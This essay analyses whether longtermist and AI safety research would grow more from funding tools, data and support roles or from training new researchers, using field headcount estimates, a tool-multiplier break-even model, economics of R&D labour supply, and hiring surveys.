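# Better tools and data or more researchers: how to expand longtermist research

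## The argument for investing in tools rather than training

Longtermist research is research chosen for its expected effect on the long-run future. Most of it deals with catastrophes that could kill much of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its main branches are the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), AI governance, biosecurity, forecasting, and global priorities research, which compares the world's problems to find where effort does the most good. Many of its researchers and funders come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible with limited money and time.

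The branches of longtermist research produce different things. Technical AI safety researchers run experiments on AI models and publish results, datasets and code. People in AI governance mostly write policy papers and draft standards. Biosecurity work ranges from laboratory research to policy, and 80,000 Hours' *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy* calls for more of it to focus on human-made pandemics, which it considers more likely than natural ones to threaten humanity's survival. Forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events. Global priorities researchers, who tend to be economists and philosophers, produce conceptual arguments. A better data pipeline might therefore save an AI safety researcher weeks without helping a philosopher.

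All of these branches depend on specialist researchers, people trained to pose and answer such questions with little supervision. Such researchers seem scarce because few people do the work and newcomers need years to learn it. The field's neglect is part of the standard case for entering it, and is one of the five core claims in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

An alternative to training more specialists is to help existing ones get more done. This can mean building research infrastructure, which is the data, software, computing and standards that many researchers share and that outlast a single project. It can also mean hiring people in supporting roles, such as engineers, data managers, research managers, research assistants and operations staff, who raise researchers' output without setting the research questions. A speaker at EA Global (2018), the effective altruism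 movement's conference, called these supporting roles "force multipliers". The speaker described research as a research organisation's core output and everything that supports it as an "enabling function".

### How many people could use a tool

A tool helps only the people who use it, so the size of the field limits what any tool can achieve. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025, reports 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at active technical AI safety organisations and 489 at non-technical ones, which do policy, governance and advocacy. Another version of the post gives 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. He fits a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical group, which would reach about 750 FTEs by autumn 2026 if the trend held.

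Hardly any tool would serve all of them. The figures below add up the rows of McAleese's lists for organisations still active in 2025. They are rough because he puts each organisation under a single heading, and they leave out his largest technical category, which is miscellaneous.

| Line of work | Subject | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The internal workings of AI models | 122 |
| Evaluations | What AI models can do, and how they behave under test | 100 |
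| LLM safety | The safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots | 82 |
| AI security | Attacks on AI systems and defences against them | 21 |
| AI control | Ways to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy | 11 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 8 |
| Non-technical, "governance" | Rules and institutions for AI | 223 |
| Non-technical, "research" | Policy and strategy studies | 161 |

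This count has errors in both directions. McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool and then estimated their staff from their websites. He lists Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. He counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a commenter from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks in question. An academic replied that the method captures people at AI safety organisations but misses researchers who do the same work under another label, and expected the undercount to be the bigger error. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the number doing the work. Many of the people he does count would never use a research tool, since the lists include 50 FTEs at the European AI Office and 20 at Pause AI, an advocacy group. Between ten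 and a couple of hundred users seems a reasonable guess for a tool aimed at one specialism.

The count covers only AI. For biosecurity, 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports spending rather than headcount. American biodefence spending rose from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, and one estimate from 2024 put global spending on disease outbreaks at around $130 billion. Work on the very worst pandemics remains especially neglected within that total, so these figures are a poor guide to how many longtermist users a biosecurity tool would have. They do suggest that biosecurity researchers can borrow a good deal from a much larger neighbouring science. Forecasting is smaller still on McAleese's two lists. Epoch AI, the only organisation he puts in that category, has 25 FTEs across both, though he counted only AI forecasters.

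### The "Force multipliers" post

"Force multipliers for EA research", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Craig Drayton, makes the argument for spending on tools instead of training. Drayton is a product developer from Melbourne who, when he wrote the post, had spent 14 years working on technology products, most recently leading the development of a data platform for climate science. The post appears to date from 2022, since a commenter recommends the next funding round of the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker that opened and closed that year.

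Drayton starts from the difficulty of becoming a specialist. Of the ten priority career reviews that 80,000 Hours had written, he found six that emphasised a technical or quantitative PhD from a top university: those on AI safety research, AI policy and strategy, China-related AI safety, global priorities research, biorisk research and forecasting. The six are not quite independent, because the China review refers readers to the other two AI reviews. In the biorisk and forecasting reviews, the question of whether the reader could get into such a PhD seems more like a test of fit than an entry requirement. Drayton also notes that 80,000 Hours does not treat an elite PhD as the only way into AI safety. Still, the reviews show that the usual route is slow and selective.

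He also quotes a warning from 80,000 Hours that most of these paths take several years of preparation and that there may be "relatively few positions available". The shortage of positions supports his case more than his point about PhDs does. If funded posts limit the field, training another graduate adds little, while a better tool helps the researchers already in those posts get more done. However, McAleese's estimates suggest that headcount grew more than Drayton feared it would. The technical side roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the non-technical side grew about fivefold. These estimates don't show how many of the new arrivals are specialists who can work without supervision.

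In Drayton's experience, researchers train for years in a narrow specialty and then work as generalists, spending much of their time on tasks where they have no comparative advantage. A researcher may be better than an engineer at both designing experiments and cleaning data, for example, but the pair will get more done if the engineer cleans the data while the researcher designs the experiments. Drayton supports his claim about researchers' time with his own work with academics and a 2020 survey on how much of their time data scientists spend preparing data. The survey covered data scientists in general, and it predates most of today's AI coding assistants. Drayton therefore offers almost no evidence about longtermist researchers in particular for the most important premise in his argument.

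The last premise is an inference. Because longtermist research is new and niche, Drayton would "expect" its supporting data, tools and complementary roles to be limited. Even if they are, the reason could be that nobody has built the tools yet, in which case early funding would achieve a lot, or that there are too few users to justify the effort. Drayton encountered the second problem with products for charitable giving, reporting in a forum comment that committed effective altruists already seemed to have what they needed, and that it is easy to think of things that "should exist" but that people do not want. Researchers are a different market from donors, but someone building tools for them could make the same mistake.

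Drayton suggests a sensible filter for this in his reply to a commenter, Patrick Liu, under the original post. Liu had proposed a workflow platform to help EA organisations assess and onboard candidates, and Drayton asked whether anything about the problem was distinctive to those organisations. If every employer has the problem, a supplier with a large market has probably already built the product, so a niche version is promising only where the niche has distinctive needs. Liu answered that small research organisations often have no human resources staff, and that he was thinking of adapting an existing product to their scale rather than writing new software.

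### What he proposed to build

Drayton proposes datasets, tooling and standards, and argues for supporting roles alongside them. For datasets, he asks what researchers could do with detailed data on millions of people's professed values and on how they judge their past decisions. His example for tooling is a "Kaggle for AI safety", after the website where data scientists compete to solve posted problems. His model for standards is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which since 1995 has given climate scientists a common framework for experiments, so that separate groups get comparable results. He says little about supporting roles, and the most concrete example comes from a commenter named Harrison, who was building a map of the arguments and evidence on AI policy questions. Harrison's project is as much a training scheme as a tool, because interns would do the literature reviews behind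 the map, which would save senior researchers time and teach the interns the field.

Others saw similar gaps. For instance, *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* calls for better engineering to run forecasts at scale and better ontologies (agreed sets of categories and definitions) for evaluation.

The precedents Drayton cites are impressive, but nearly all come from much bigger fields. Machine learning researchers have cited several benchmark datasets more than 100,000 times. The latest round of the climate project drew on 49 modelling groups and more than 1,000 scientists, more than McAleese counts in all of technical AI safety. Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, ran on two staff and supplied training data for GPT-3, but it is useful to anyone who needs a large amount of text. A tool could still serve 120 interpretability researchers well, but the success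 of shared data in bigger fields isn't enough to show that it would.

Drayton's post is best read as a hypothesis from someone who knew how to build products but was still learning who needed them. He called his understanding of EA research areas "nascent", invited readers to correct naive errors, and asked what people had already tried. He was also looking for a job or seed funding in this line of work.

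### Separating the claims

The post's central claim is that making longtermist researchers more productive "may be significantly easier, cheaper and faster" than adding to their number, "while providing equivalent value". Some parts of this claim could be true while others are false.

The first argument for tools is that they are cheaper. Each extra trainee costs roughly as much as the last, whereas most of a tool's cost comes before anyone uses it, and further users add little. The comparison therefore depends on how many people could use the tool, what share of them use it in their ordinary work, and how much more each of them then produces. Testing the claim would require a tool's full cost, including maintenance, and the measured change in its users' output. It would also require the cost of a training programme per person who goes on to do the research and would not have done so otherwise.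 Download figures and graduate numbers are much easier to find, but they don't measure the change in output or how many people the training brought into research.

Investing in tools may not produce research sooner than training does, though speed looks like the safest of the claims. A programmer can write a useful library in months while a PhD takes years, but some of Drayton's own examples were slow. GroupLens, a research project that runs a film-rating website, has been collecting ratings since 1995 to reach 25 million, and the climate project is as old. Training can also be quicker than a PhD, now that short fellowships bring people into AI safety. To compare the two, we would need to know how long it takes to get from funding a tool to the first research that depended on it, and from the start of someone's training to their first independent work.

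Equivalent value is much harder to check. Suppose a tool lets twenty researchers do 5% more each. In quantity, that is one researcher-equivalent, the output one more average researcher would add in the same period. But the twenty will mostly do more of what they were already doing, while a new colleague might ask a question none of them had thought of, and might be supervising others in ten years. A shared dataset can also pull people towards whatever it measures. Counting papers would miss these effects. Better evidence would come from expert judgements of quality, or from cases where a field suddenly lost or gained people in one place and equipment in another.

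Drayton argues that even if tools turn out no cheaper, spending on the supporting ecosystem might "at least not be subject to currently central constraints", so a funder who had run out of good trainees or mentors could still put money to use there. This holds only if the people who build the tools come from outside the pool of scarce people. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since Drayton remarks that entrepreneurial product development is relatively neglected within EA. Data on which vacancies stay open longest would help test this.

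Drayton also argues that ready-made data and tools would let more people contribute, since people with doctorates from elite universities are a fraction of a percent of the world's population. He worries that if becoming a commercial machine learning engineer stays, say, 30 times easier than working on AI safety (an illustrative figure), safety work cannot keep pace with AI capabilities. A reader of McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the forum LessWrong roughly estimated that capabilities research is growing 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. If better tools do bring in new people, they increase the number of researchers as well as their productivity, so the choice between tools and training is less sharp than Drayton's post implies. However, open tools may also speed up capabilities researchers. A record of who publishes in an area before and after a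 tool appears, including their training and institutions, would help show whether tools bring in new people and whether the newcomers' work holds up.

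## A model of when a tool beats a new researcher

A calculation can show roughly how big a field has to be before a tool pays for itself, but it can't settle Drayton's claim that tools are cheaper, because nobody has good values for most of the inputs.

### The tool multiplier

Suppose a researcher spends a share f of working time on tasks that a tool can speed up, such as cleaning data, and the tool makes those tasks s times faster. Work that used to take a week now takes 1 − f of a week for everything else, plus f/s for the faster tasks. Dividing the old time by the new gives the tool multiplier m, which is a researcher's output with the tool divided by the output without it:

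m = 1/(1 − f + f/s)

If f is 0.4 and s is 2, the week's work takes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of a week, so m is 1.25. Even a tool that did its tasks instantly could not raise m above 1/(1 − f), or 1.67 here, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967.

A developer can raise m by making the tool faster at the same tasks or by extending it to more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI systems doing AI research, makes a similar distinction. In that model, better technology gets more research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the example above, doubling the speed-up to s = 4 happens to give the same multiplier, 1.43, as widening the tool's coverage to f = 0.6. But the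 wider tool has a higher ceiling, 2.5 instead of 1.67.

For a whole field, let N be the number of researchers who could use the tool, and let a be the share of them who adopt it in their ordinary work. The field gains N·a·(m − 1) researcher-equivalents. With 100 researchers, 30% adoption and a multiplier m of 1.25, the gain is 7.5 researcher-equivalents for as long as the tool lasts.

### A worked example

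All the inputs in this example are invented except the discount rate, which comes from cost models of AI safety training programmes.

The tool takes a year and $1.5 million to build, then runs for three years at $0.25 million a year, for a total of $2.25 million. Thirty percent of the field adopts it and gets the multiplier of 1.25. Training costs $250,000 per additional researcher, meaning someone who would not have done the work otherwise. That person starts after two years and works for five at $150,000 a year, for a total of $1 million.

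The research discount rate is 20% a year, so a year of research counts as 0.8 of a year if it starts one year from now and 0.64 if it starts in two. The new researcher's five years add up to 2.15 discounted research years, at about $465,000 each. The tool's three years of use add up to 1.95. In a field of 100 people, the tool adds the equivalent of 7.5 researchers over that time, or 14.6 discounted research years, at about $154,000 each. In a field of 10, the tool costs the same but adds a tenth as many discounted research years, at $1.54 million each. The two options cost the same per discounted research year when the field has about 33 people.

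In other words, the tool needs about ten regular users, however large the field is. By McAleese's 2025 counts, 30% adoption would be more than enough in interpretability (122 FTEs) and evaluations (100). In AI security, which has 21, almost half would need to use the tool, and in AI control, which has 11, nine in ten would. Agent foundations has only eight people, which is too few even if all of them used it.

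The table shows how the break-even point moves when one input changes and the rest stay as they were.

| Change to the example | Break-even field size |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Adoption of 10% | 99 |
| Adoption of 60% | 17 |
| Tool speeds up 20% of working time | 74 |
| Tool speeds up 60% of working time | 19 |
| Tool lasts one year | 63 |
| Tool lasts five years | 29 |
| Tool takes two years to build, at the same cost | 41 |
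| Training is half as successful ($500,000 per additional researcher) | 26 |
| Training is twice as successful ($125,000) | 38 |
| New researcher starts after four years | 21 |
| Someone else pays the new researcher's salary | 132 |
| No discounting of research | 50 |

A tool's value in the model depends mostly on what share of researchers adopt it and how much of their working time it affects. Surveys give some idea of how researchers spend their time, but builders usually have to guess at adoption until the tool exists. Expected adoption also has to include the risk that the tool fails outright. If half of all such tools end up with no users, expected adoption falls to 15% and the break-even field doubles to 66 people. Halving the success rate of training matters much less, because three quarters of the cost of a new researcher is salary.

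The result depends most on who pays that salary. If a university or a company does, the funder pays only for training, at about $116,000 per discounted research year, and the tool then beats a new researcher only in a field larger than interpretability. This calculation treats the employer's money as free, which seems fair if the employer would otherwise have spent it on something of little long-run importance, but much less fair if the employer is another longtermist organisation with a fixed budget.

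Discounting research but not money also has the odd effect of making a ten-year tool or career look worse than a five-year one. A tool's tenth year costs as much to run as its first, but the research done in it counts for about a tenth as much, so a ten-year tool breaks even at 32 people. For the same reason, a ten-year career costs $613,000 per discounted research year, compared with $465,000 for a five-year one. A funder can decide later whether to keep paying, so this doesn't mean long careers are bad value. Discounting money by 5% a year as well only moves the main break-even point from 33 to 37 people.

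The same arithmetic applies to supporting roles, where the size of the field hardly matters. Suppose an engineer earns the same $150,000, starts at once, stays for five years, and raises the output of each researcher they support by 25%. Supporting two researchers costs about $446,000 per discounted research year, slightly less than training a new researcher, and supporting four costs $223,000. So a group too small to justify its own software might still be right to hire an engineer, provided its researchers have enough work to hand over. It seems doubtful that the mathematicians in agent foundations do.

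### What the formula leaves out

The tool in the example frees a fifth of each user's week, and the formula counts all of that time as research. But some of it may go to email, meetings or grant applications. If half of it does, the gain per user halves to 12.5% and the break-even field size doubles to 66 people.

Speeding up one step can also leave more work waiting at the next. A team that prepares its experiments in half the time may still have to wait for computing power, or for a senior colleague to read the results. If the next step can handle only 10% more work, output rises by 10% whatever the multiplier is, and the break-even field grows to 83. Productivity gains in coding, for example, tend to produce smaller gains in released software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several such bottlenecks in AI research. AI agents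 may help with only some parts of the process, perhaps because they lack research taste, and then a shortage of human labour holds back the rest. High-quality data and computing power for experiments could also run short.

The formula also gives every researcher the same weight, but a few people may produce much of the output. If 10 of the 100 researchers in a field produce half of its work, and the 30 adopters all come from the other 90, the tool adds about 4 researcher-equivalents instead of 7.5. If the 30 adopters include all ten, it adds about 15. A tool builder could therefore learn more by interviewing those ten than by surveying the whole field. This unevenness also complicates the case for training, since most trainees in such a field would produce less than the average and much of the value would come from the occasional exceptional one.

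Some tools change the quality of research rather than its speed. A common standard that makes results comparable across groups may save nobody any time, in which case s is 1 and the formula gives a gain of zero. A new dataset might make possible a study that nobody could have done before, so there is no earlier working time to compare. The formula can also overstate a tool's value, because a tool that makes it easier to write mediocre papers would score well.

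Finally, doubling the number of researchers may not double progress, since some of them will duplicate each other's work. Economists often model this by raising the amount of research labour to a power, and Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model of this kind. A power below 1 means diminishing returns, which lower the value of a researcher-equivalent whether it comes from a tool or a new researcher. This shouldn't change the ranking much, unless the tool itself reduces duplication, as a shared dataset might.

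### Complements and substitutes

The multiplier formula also assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Every paper takes a set amount of data cleaning and a set amount of thinking, and extra clean data is no use without extra thought. In practice, researchers can adjust these proportions somewhat. Someone who can clean data ten times faster may take on questions that need more data and less theory.

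Economists describe this kind of flexibility with a production function, a formula that gives output in terms of inputs. A common choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is between 0 and 1, they are still complements, and a shortage of one eventually limits output however much there is of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and output can keep growing with only one of them.

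If tasks combine in this way and researchers divide their time as well as they can, the multiplier becomes:

m = [(1 − f) + f·s^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 gives the earlier formula, and as σ approaches 1 the expression approaches s^f. The choice of σ barely matters for the tool in the example, which doubles the speed of 40% of the work. The multiplier is 1.25 when σ is 0, 1.28 when it is 0.5 and 1.32 when it is 1. For a tool that does the same tasks ten times faster, the multipliers are 1.56, 1.89 and 2.51. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes, without measuring it, that σ is between 0 and 1 for the tasks in AI research. If that is about right, the simple formula works well for ordinary software but may underestimate the gain from AI systems that do some tasks very fast.

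The same function can describe how researchers and infrastructure combine across a field. With L researchers and an amount K of infrastructure, output is:

Y = [b·K^r + (1 − b)·L^r]^(1/r), where σ = 1/(1 − r)

Here b sets the relative importance of infrastructure. At any finite σ, more infrastructure makes an additional researcher more valuable, and more researchers make additional infrastructure more valuable, but how much depends on σ. If infrastructure accounts for a fifth of the value of output, 10% more infrastructure raises the output of an additional researcher by about 4% when σ is 0.5, but by less than 1% when σ is 2.5.

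When σ is well below 1, a funder who puts the whole budget into either researchers or infrastructure will soon get little extra research from it. If the two matter equally at the start and σ is 0.5, even unlimited infrastructure could at most double the output of a fixed group of researchers. When σ is high, the funder can mostly buy whichever is cheaper. So it may be more useful to ask whether a particular field is short of tools or researchers than whether tools beat training in general.

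The available estimates of σ come from AI companies and concern computing power, and they differ widely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ at 2.58 when the second input is the total computing power available for research, which means researchers and computing substitute for each other easily. When the second input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and suggests that the two inputs are near-perfect complements. The paper notes that much of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training over time, that cause and effect are hard to separate, and that the model treats all researchers as equally good.

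For safety researchers, the difference may depend on whether their questions need the largest models. Researchers can make up for limited computing with ingenuity if a small model can teach them what they need, but probably not if they study behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. In that case, access to computing could be worth more to them than another colleague. None of these estimates covers datasets or software, or the fields of biosecurity and philosophy.

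If tools and researchers turn out to be complements, improvements in general-purpose tools strengthen the case for training, a point missing from Drayton's post. These tools are getting better without any longtermist funding, and as they become abundant, people become the scarce input. Using the gains that AI engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that, since coding agents arrived, each one-unit increase in model capabilities on the index they use has raised productivity in AI research and development by around 9%. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets σ to 1 for scientists and computing in its growth model, but notes that if scientists were harder to replace than that, the best investment path might involve spending more on them. Cheap general-purpose tools can also shorten the useful life of purpose-built ones. A data-cleaning package that would have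 lasted five years may last only one if an AI assistant can soon do the same job.

### When researchers are scarce

So far the calculation has assumed a fixed salary of $150,000. But if trained researchers are scarce, extra research spending may partly just raise their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argued that this had happened in American research and development (R&D). Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and higher pay does little to increase the supply of R&D workers, so a significant part of any extra government spending goes into higher wages. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of R&D policy might be 30–50% too high. He also argued that government money crowds out private research, because companies without government support have to pay the higher wages too.

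Goolsbee's evidence came from survey data on the wages of scientific staff. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer 2001) reports that federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy during the defence build-up of 1980–84, and that Goolsbee estimated this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. *rerouting the pork barrel*, a column about his findings, reports no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers.

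Romer points out that spending on researchers' salaries equals the number of researchers times their average wage. If the number of researchers is fixed, all the extra spending goes into higher wages. If instead a 1% rise in pay brings in 0.5% more researchers, a 10% increase in salary spending would raise pay by 6.6% and the number of researchers by only 3.2%.

Later studies suggest that the effect is real but often smaller than this. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) found that in Dutch companies between 1997 and 2004, a 10% increase in the fraction of the wage covered by the government's tax scheme raised R&D wages by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used changes in defence spending to study 26 industries across rich countries, along with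 a large sample of French firms. It found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to 5–6% more privately funded R&D on average, the opposite of crowding out. One possible explanation Moretti and colleagues give is that public money pays for laboratories and for scientists' learning, which companies can then use in other projects.

Moretti and colleagues also looked at jobs and pay separately. In their simpler regressions, the number of R&D workers rose considerably more than wages, perhaps because people moved in from other industries or countries. Estimates that use defence spending to isolate cause and effect show the same pattern for French industries, but they are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion for the international data or for individual French firms. The evidence on headcount is therefore weaker than the evidence against crowding out.

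How far this applies to longtermist research depends on where its new people can come from. The field is tiny compared with machine learning or biology, so it might be able to recruit from them without affecting wages outside the field. Romer found that American doctoral programmes similarly drew on outside recruits as they expanded between 1986 and 1995. The number of science and engineering PhDs going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 a year, while the number going to non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. But people who can pose good longtermist questions without supervision are much rarer than people who can train a neural network, and their supply over a year or two is probably close to fixed.

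If so, the worst option is to offer more grants and salaries for researchers who are already trained, which neither Drayton nor the worked example considers. When the supply of these researchers is fixed, an organisation that hires one takes that person from another organisation. Training adds to the supply, and Romer concludes that governments should subsidise the education of scientists more and demand for them less. Trainees still need posts to move into, though, and they need to know that those posts exist, which Romer thought American universities handled badly. When his research assistant requested application materials from 60 leading science and engineering programmes, none sent information on what its graduates earned, whereas seven of ten business schools did.

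Inelastic supply of researchers also strengthens the case for tools, up to a point. Romer notes that computers and laboratory equipment may be in elastic supply even when scientists are not, and that subsidising equipment directly is a much cheaper way to get more of it than subsidising research spending as a whole. Equipment made up only 5–7% of research spending at American universities in the 1990s. Longtermist organisations buy so little of the world's computing and software engineering that their purchases won't affect prices. A good tool may still raise researchers' pay by making each of them more valuable to employers, but it produces the additional research even if pay rises.

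Both options use some of the time of specialists, who are scarce. A specialised tool needs advice from researchers who understand the problem, and trainees need supervisors. If building the tool in the example takes a year of one specialist's time at the outset, the break-even field grows from 33 people to 40. If we count only supervision, at three months of a specialist's time per trainee, it shrinks from 33 to 29. Counting both costs puts it at about 36, close to the original 33. A project that needed three specialists for a year, as a carefully labelled dataset easily might, would break even only in a field of about 50, with the trainee's supervision also counted.

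## Surveys of researchers' time and of missing roles

The worked example assumed that a tool could speed up 40% of a researcher's work. Drayton cites a 2020 survey by Anaconda, a company that distributes data science software, through the news article *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds*. Respondents reported spending 45% of their time preparing data, but the question they were asked makes this weaker support for the 40% assumption than it seems.

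### How much time a tool could save

Anaconda's *2020 State of Data Science* surveyed 2,360 people from more than 100 countries online between February and April 2020. Anaconda recruited them through social media and its email list, and offered a prize draw. The survey asked how much of their time in their current job went on each of six tasks, and 1,099 people answered. On average, they reported spending 19% of their time loading data, 26% cleaning it, 21% visualising it, 11% selecting models, 12% training and scoring them, and 11% deploying them.

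The answers had to add up to 100%, but the six options leave out reading, writing, meetings and administration, so the 45% is better read as a share of hands-on data work than of the whole week. If hands-on work fills 60% of the week (a made-up figure), preparing data takes 27% of the week. A tool that doubles the speed of data preparation then has a multiplier of 1.16 instead of 1.29, and the break-even field size in the worked example grows from 28 people to 53.

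Later surveys give somewhat lower numbers. VentureBeat's *What are data scientists' biggest concerns?* reports that respondents to Anaconda's 2022 survey spent 38% of their time on data preparation and cleansing. According to *Data Scientists on Data Science*, that survey reached 3,493 students, teachers and employees. The 2020 survey split this work into two categories with different names, so the fall from 45% may not mean much. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, didn't use the fixed list in its 2023 survey. According to JetBrains' *Data Science*, it asked what percentage of "your team's time is spent managing, cleaning, or labeling data". Nearly half of respondents said 30% or more, and the rest said less, but they were guessing about their colleagues' time as well as their own.

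How well this applies to longtermist research depends on the branch. The closest match is probably researchers who evaluate AI models or study their internal workings, since they also process large amounts of data in code. But they often produce that data themselves by running experiments, so they may have fewer broken records to repair than an analyst who inherits a company's sales database. Few of them deploy models for customers. Governance work is much less similar, and faster data cleaning would barely help it. MATS Research, part of a fellowship programme that trains AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts, in meetings and in writing.

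The surveys are also old for this purpose. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build entire features without help. Researchers who spent time writing data-loading scripts in 2020 may now spend it checking scripts that an agent wrote. Some data cleaning is also research, because a person who reads through messy model transcripts may notice a behaviour that nobody was looking for, and would lose that chance by handing the job over.

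40% seems too high for most longtermist researchers, though it could be right for some technical ones. A developer could learn more by asking ten likely users to log their hours for two weeks than from any of these surveys.

### What organisations say they lack

AI safety organisations complain most clearly about a shortage of senior researchers. MATS Research's interviewees described many talented juniors trying to enter the field and too few people able to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore pick people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar problem from more than ten hiring managers, who had trouble finding people able to lead work independently.

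MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. It also runs a training programme and asks for donations at the end of its report. Still, a programme that brings juniors into the field has little to gain from reporting that employers can't absorb them, so the finding seems fairly credible.

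Some larger organisations in the MATS interviews had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules, rather than a shortage of people, stopped them.

The shortage of senior researchers strengthens the case for data tools only if those researchers still do a lot of data work themselves and would use the hours saved to mentor someone. An hour of their time is worth more than an average hour, but the scarce activity is supervision, which data tools don't make faster.

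Research managers address the problem more directly. MATS employs them to guide and coordinate the researchers on its programme, which takes some of the load off mentors. MATS Research calls people in such roles "Amplifiers" and found growing demand for them, especially in governance, where they turn technical work into action. This finding is partly a forecast. According to a reply to a reader's question, MATS had not expressly assessed how well its previous report, from 2024, had held up, although that report's broad types of role still seemed solid.

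Experienced engineers are the ones in short supply. MATS Research's interviewees found that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they can tell when the generated code is badly designed. Juniors tend to accept it, and someone then has to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. This weakens one version of the argument for supporting roles, in which a cheap junior programmer does routine coding for an expensive researcher. An AI agent may soon do that coding more cheaply, leaving the engineer to do the design and checking that juniors find hardest.

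Reports disagree about how scarce operations staff are. In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates wrote in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that research vacancies at many organisations attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often draw hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements. They drew on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and were announcing a training programme for generalists at the time. *AI Safety Is Maturing. Is Its Generalist Talent Pipeline?*, also from 2026, is based on seven conversations, one of them a follow-up, and a written answer. Several participants said the field lacks senior people who have run things outside it. But the leader of a small research organisation said operations hiring was not among its main problems, because a referral had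 recently filled the gap.

The interviewers also heard that organisations may lack procedures as much as people. One participant had joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to reconstruct them. Shared templates and record-keeping are also infrastructure. They are probably cheap, and they would make the next operations hire more useful.

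Rethink Priorities' older *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered the whole effective altruism movement. At a meeting of the movement's leaders, 25 people rated how valuable various skills would be to recruit over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy came top with an average of 6.8, and philosophical training scored 3.0. Management, policy expertise and media skills scored well, while a wide range of technical skills, including software development, scored lower. These ratings count somewhat against Drayton's belief that the movement neglects product builders, unless the leaders undervalue the skills they neglect. The leaders are also a poor sample for this question, since the organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions, and they had only 30 minutes to complete the entire survey.

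Rethink Priorities also asked how much money would make an organisation indifferent to leaving a post empty. The average answer was about $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. Respondents found these questions hard, and their answers varied by a factor of a hundred or more. Still, the gap between junior and senior hires fits what MATS Research heard a year later.

### Clay's argument about fellowships

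Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, blames organisations' shortage of managers and operations staff on the way people enter the field. He counted over 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, and knew of only three of these for people who didn't want to be researchers. Those three were the hardest to get into, with acceptance rates of 2% or less, compared with under 5% for the research fellowships.

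Clay argues that this has three effects. First, fellowships admit people for their research ability, who then stay and fill other jobs too, using what may be their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding at advocacy or government work. Second, newcomers see fellowships as the approved way in and keep applying instead of writing to organisations about other work. Third, employers take a fellowship as a sign of commitment to the mission. Clay imagines two candidates for a senior management job: a former MATS fellow who rose to research manager, and an MBA who managed people at a technology company. He thinks many employers would see the former fellow as more committed, even if the MBA had made large sacrifices for the cause.

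Clay's evidence is thin, as he partly admits. He spent about 30 hours on the question and writes that there is very little data or consensus on what AI safety needs, though most of the people he spoke to agreed that research was not the scarcest skill. He also cites Rethink Priorities' survey of 25 leaders in support. His non-research roles also include advocates, policy staff and founders, most of whom don't make researchers more productive, and he hardly mentions engineers or data managers. So even if his post is right about the field as a whole, it provides little evidence about force multipliers.

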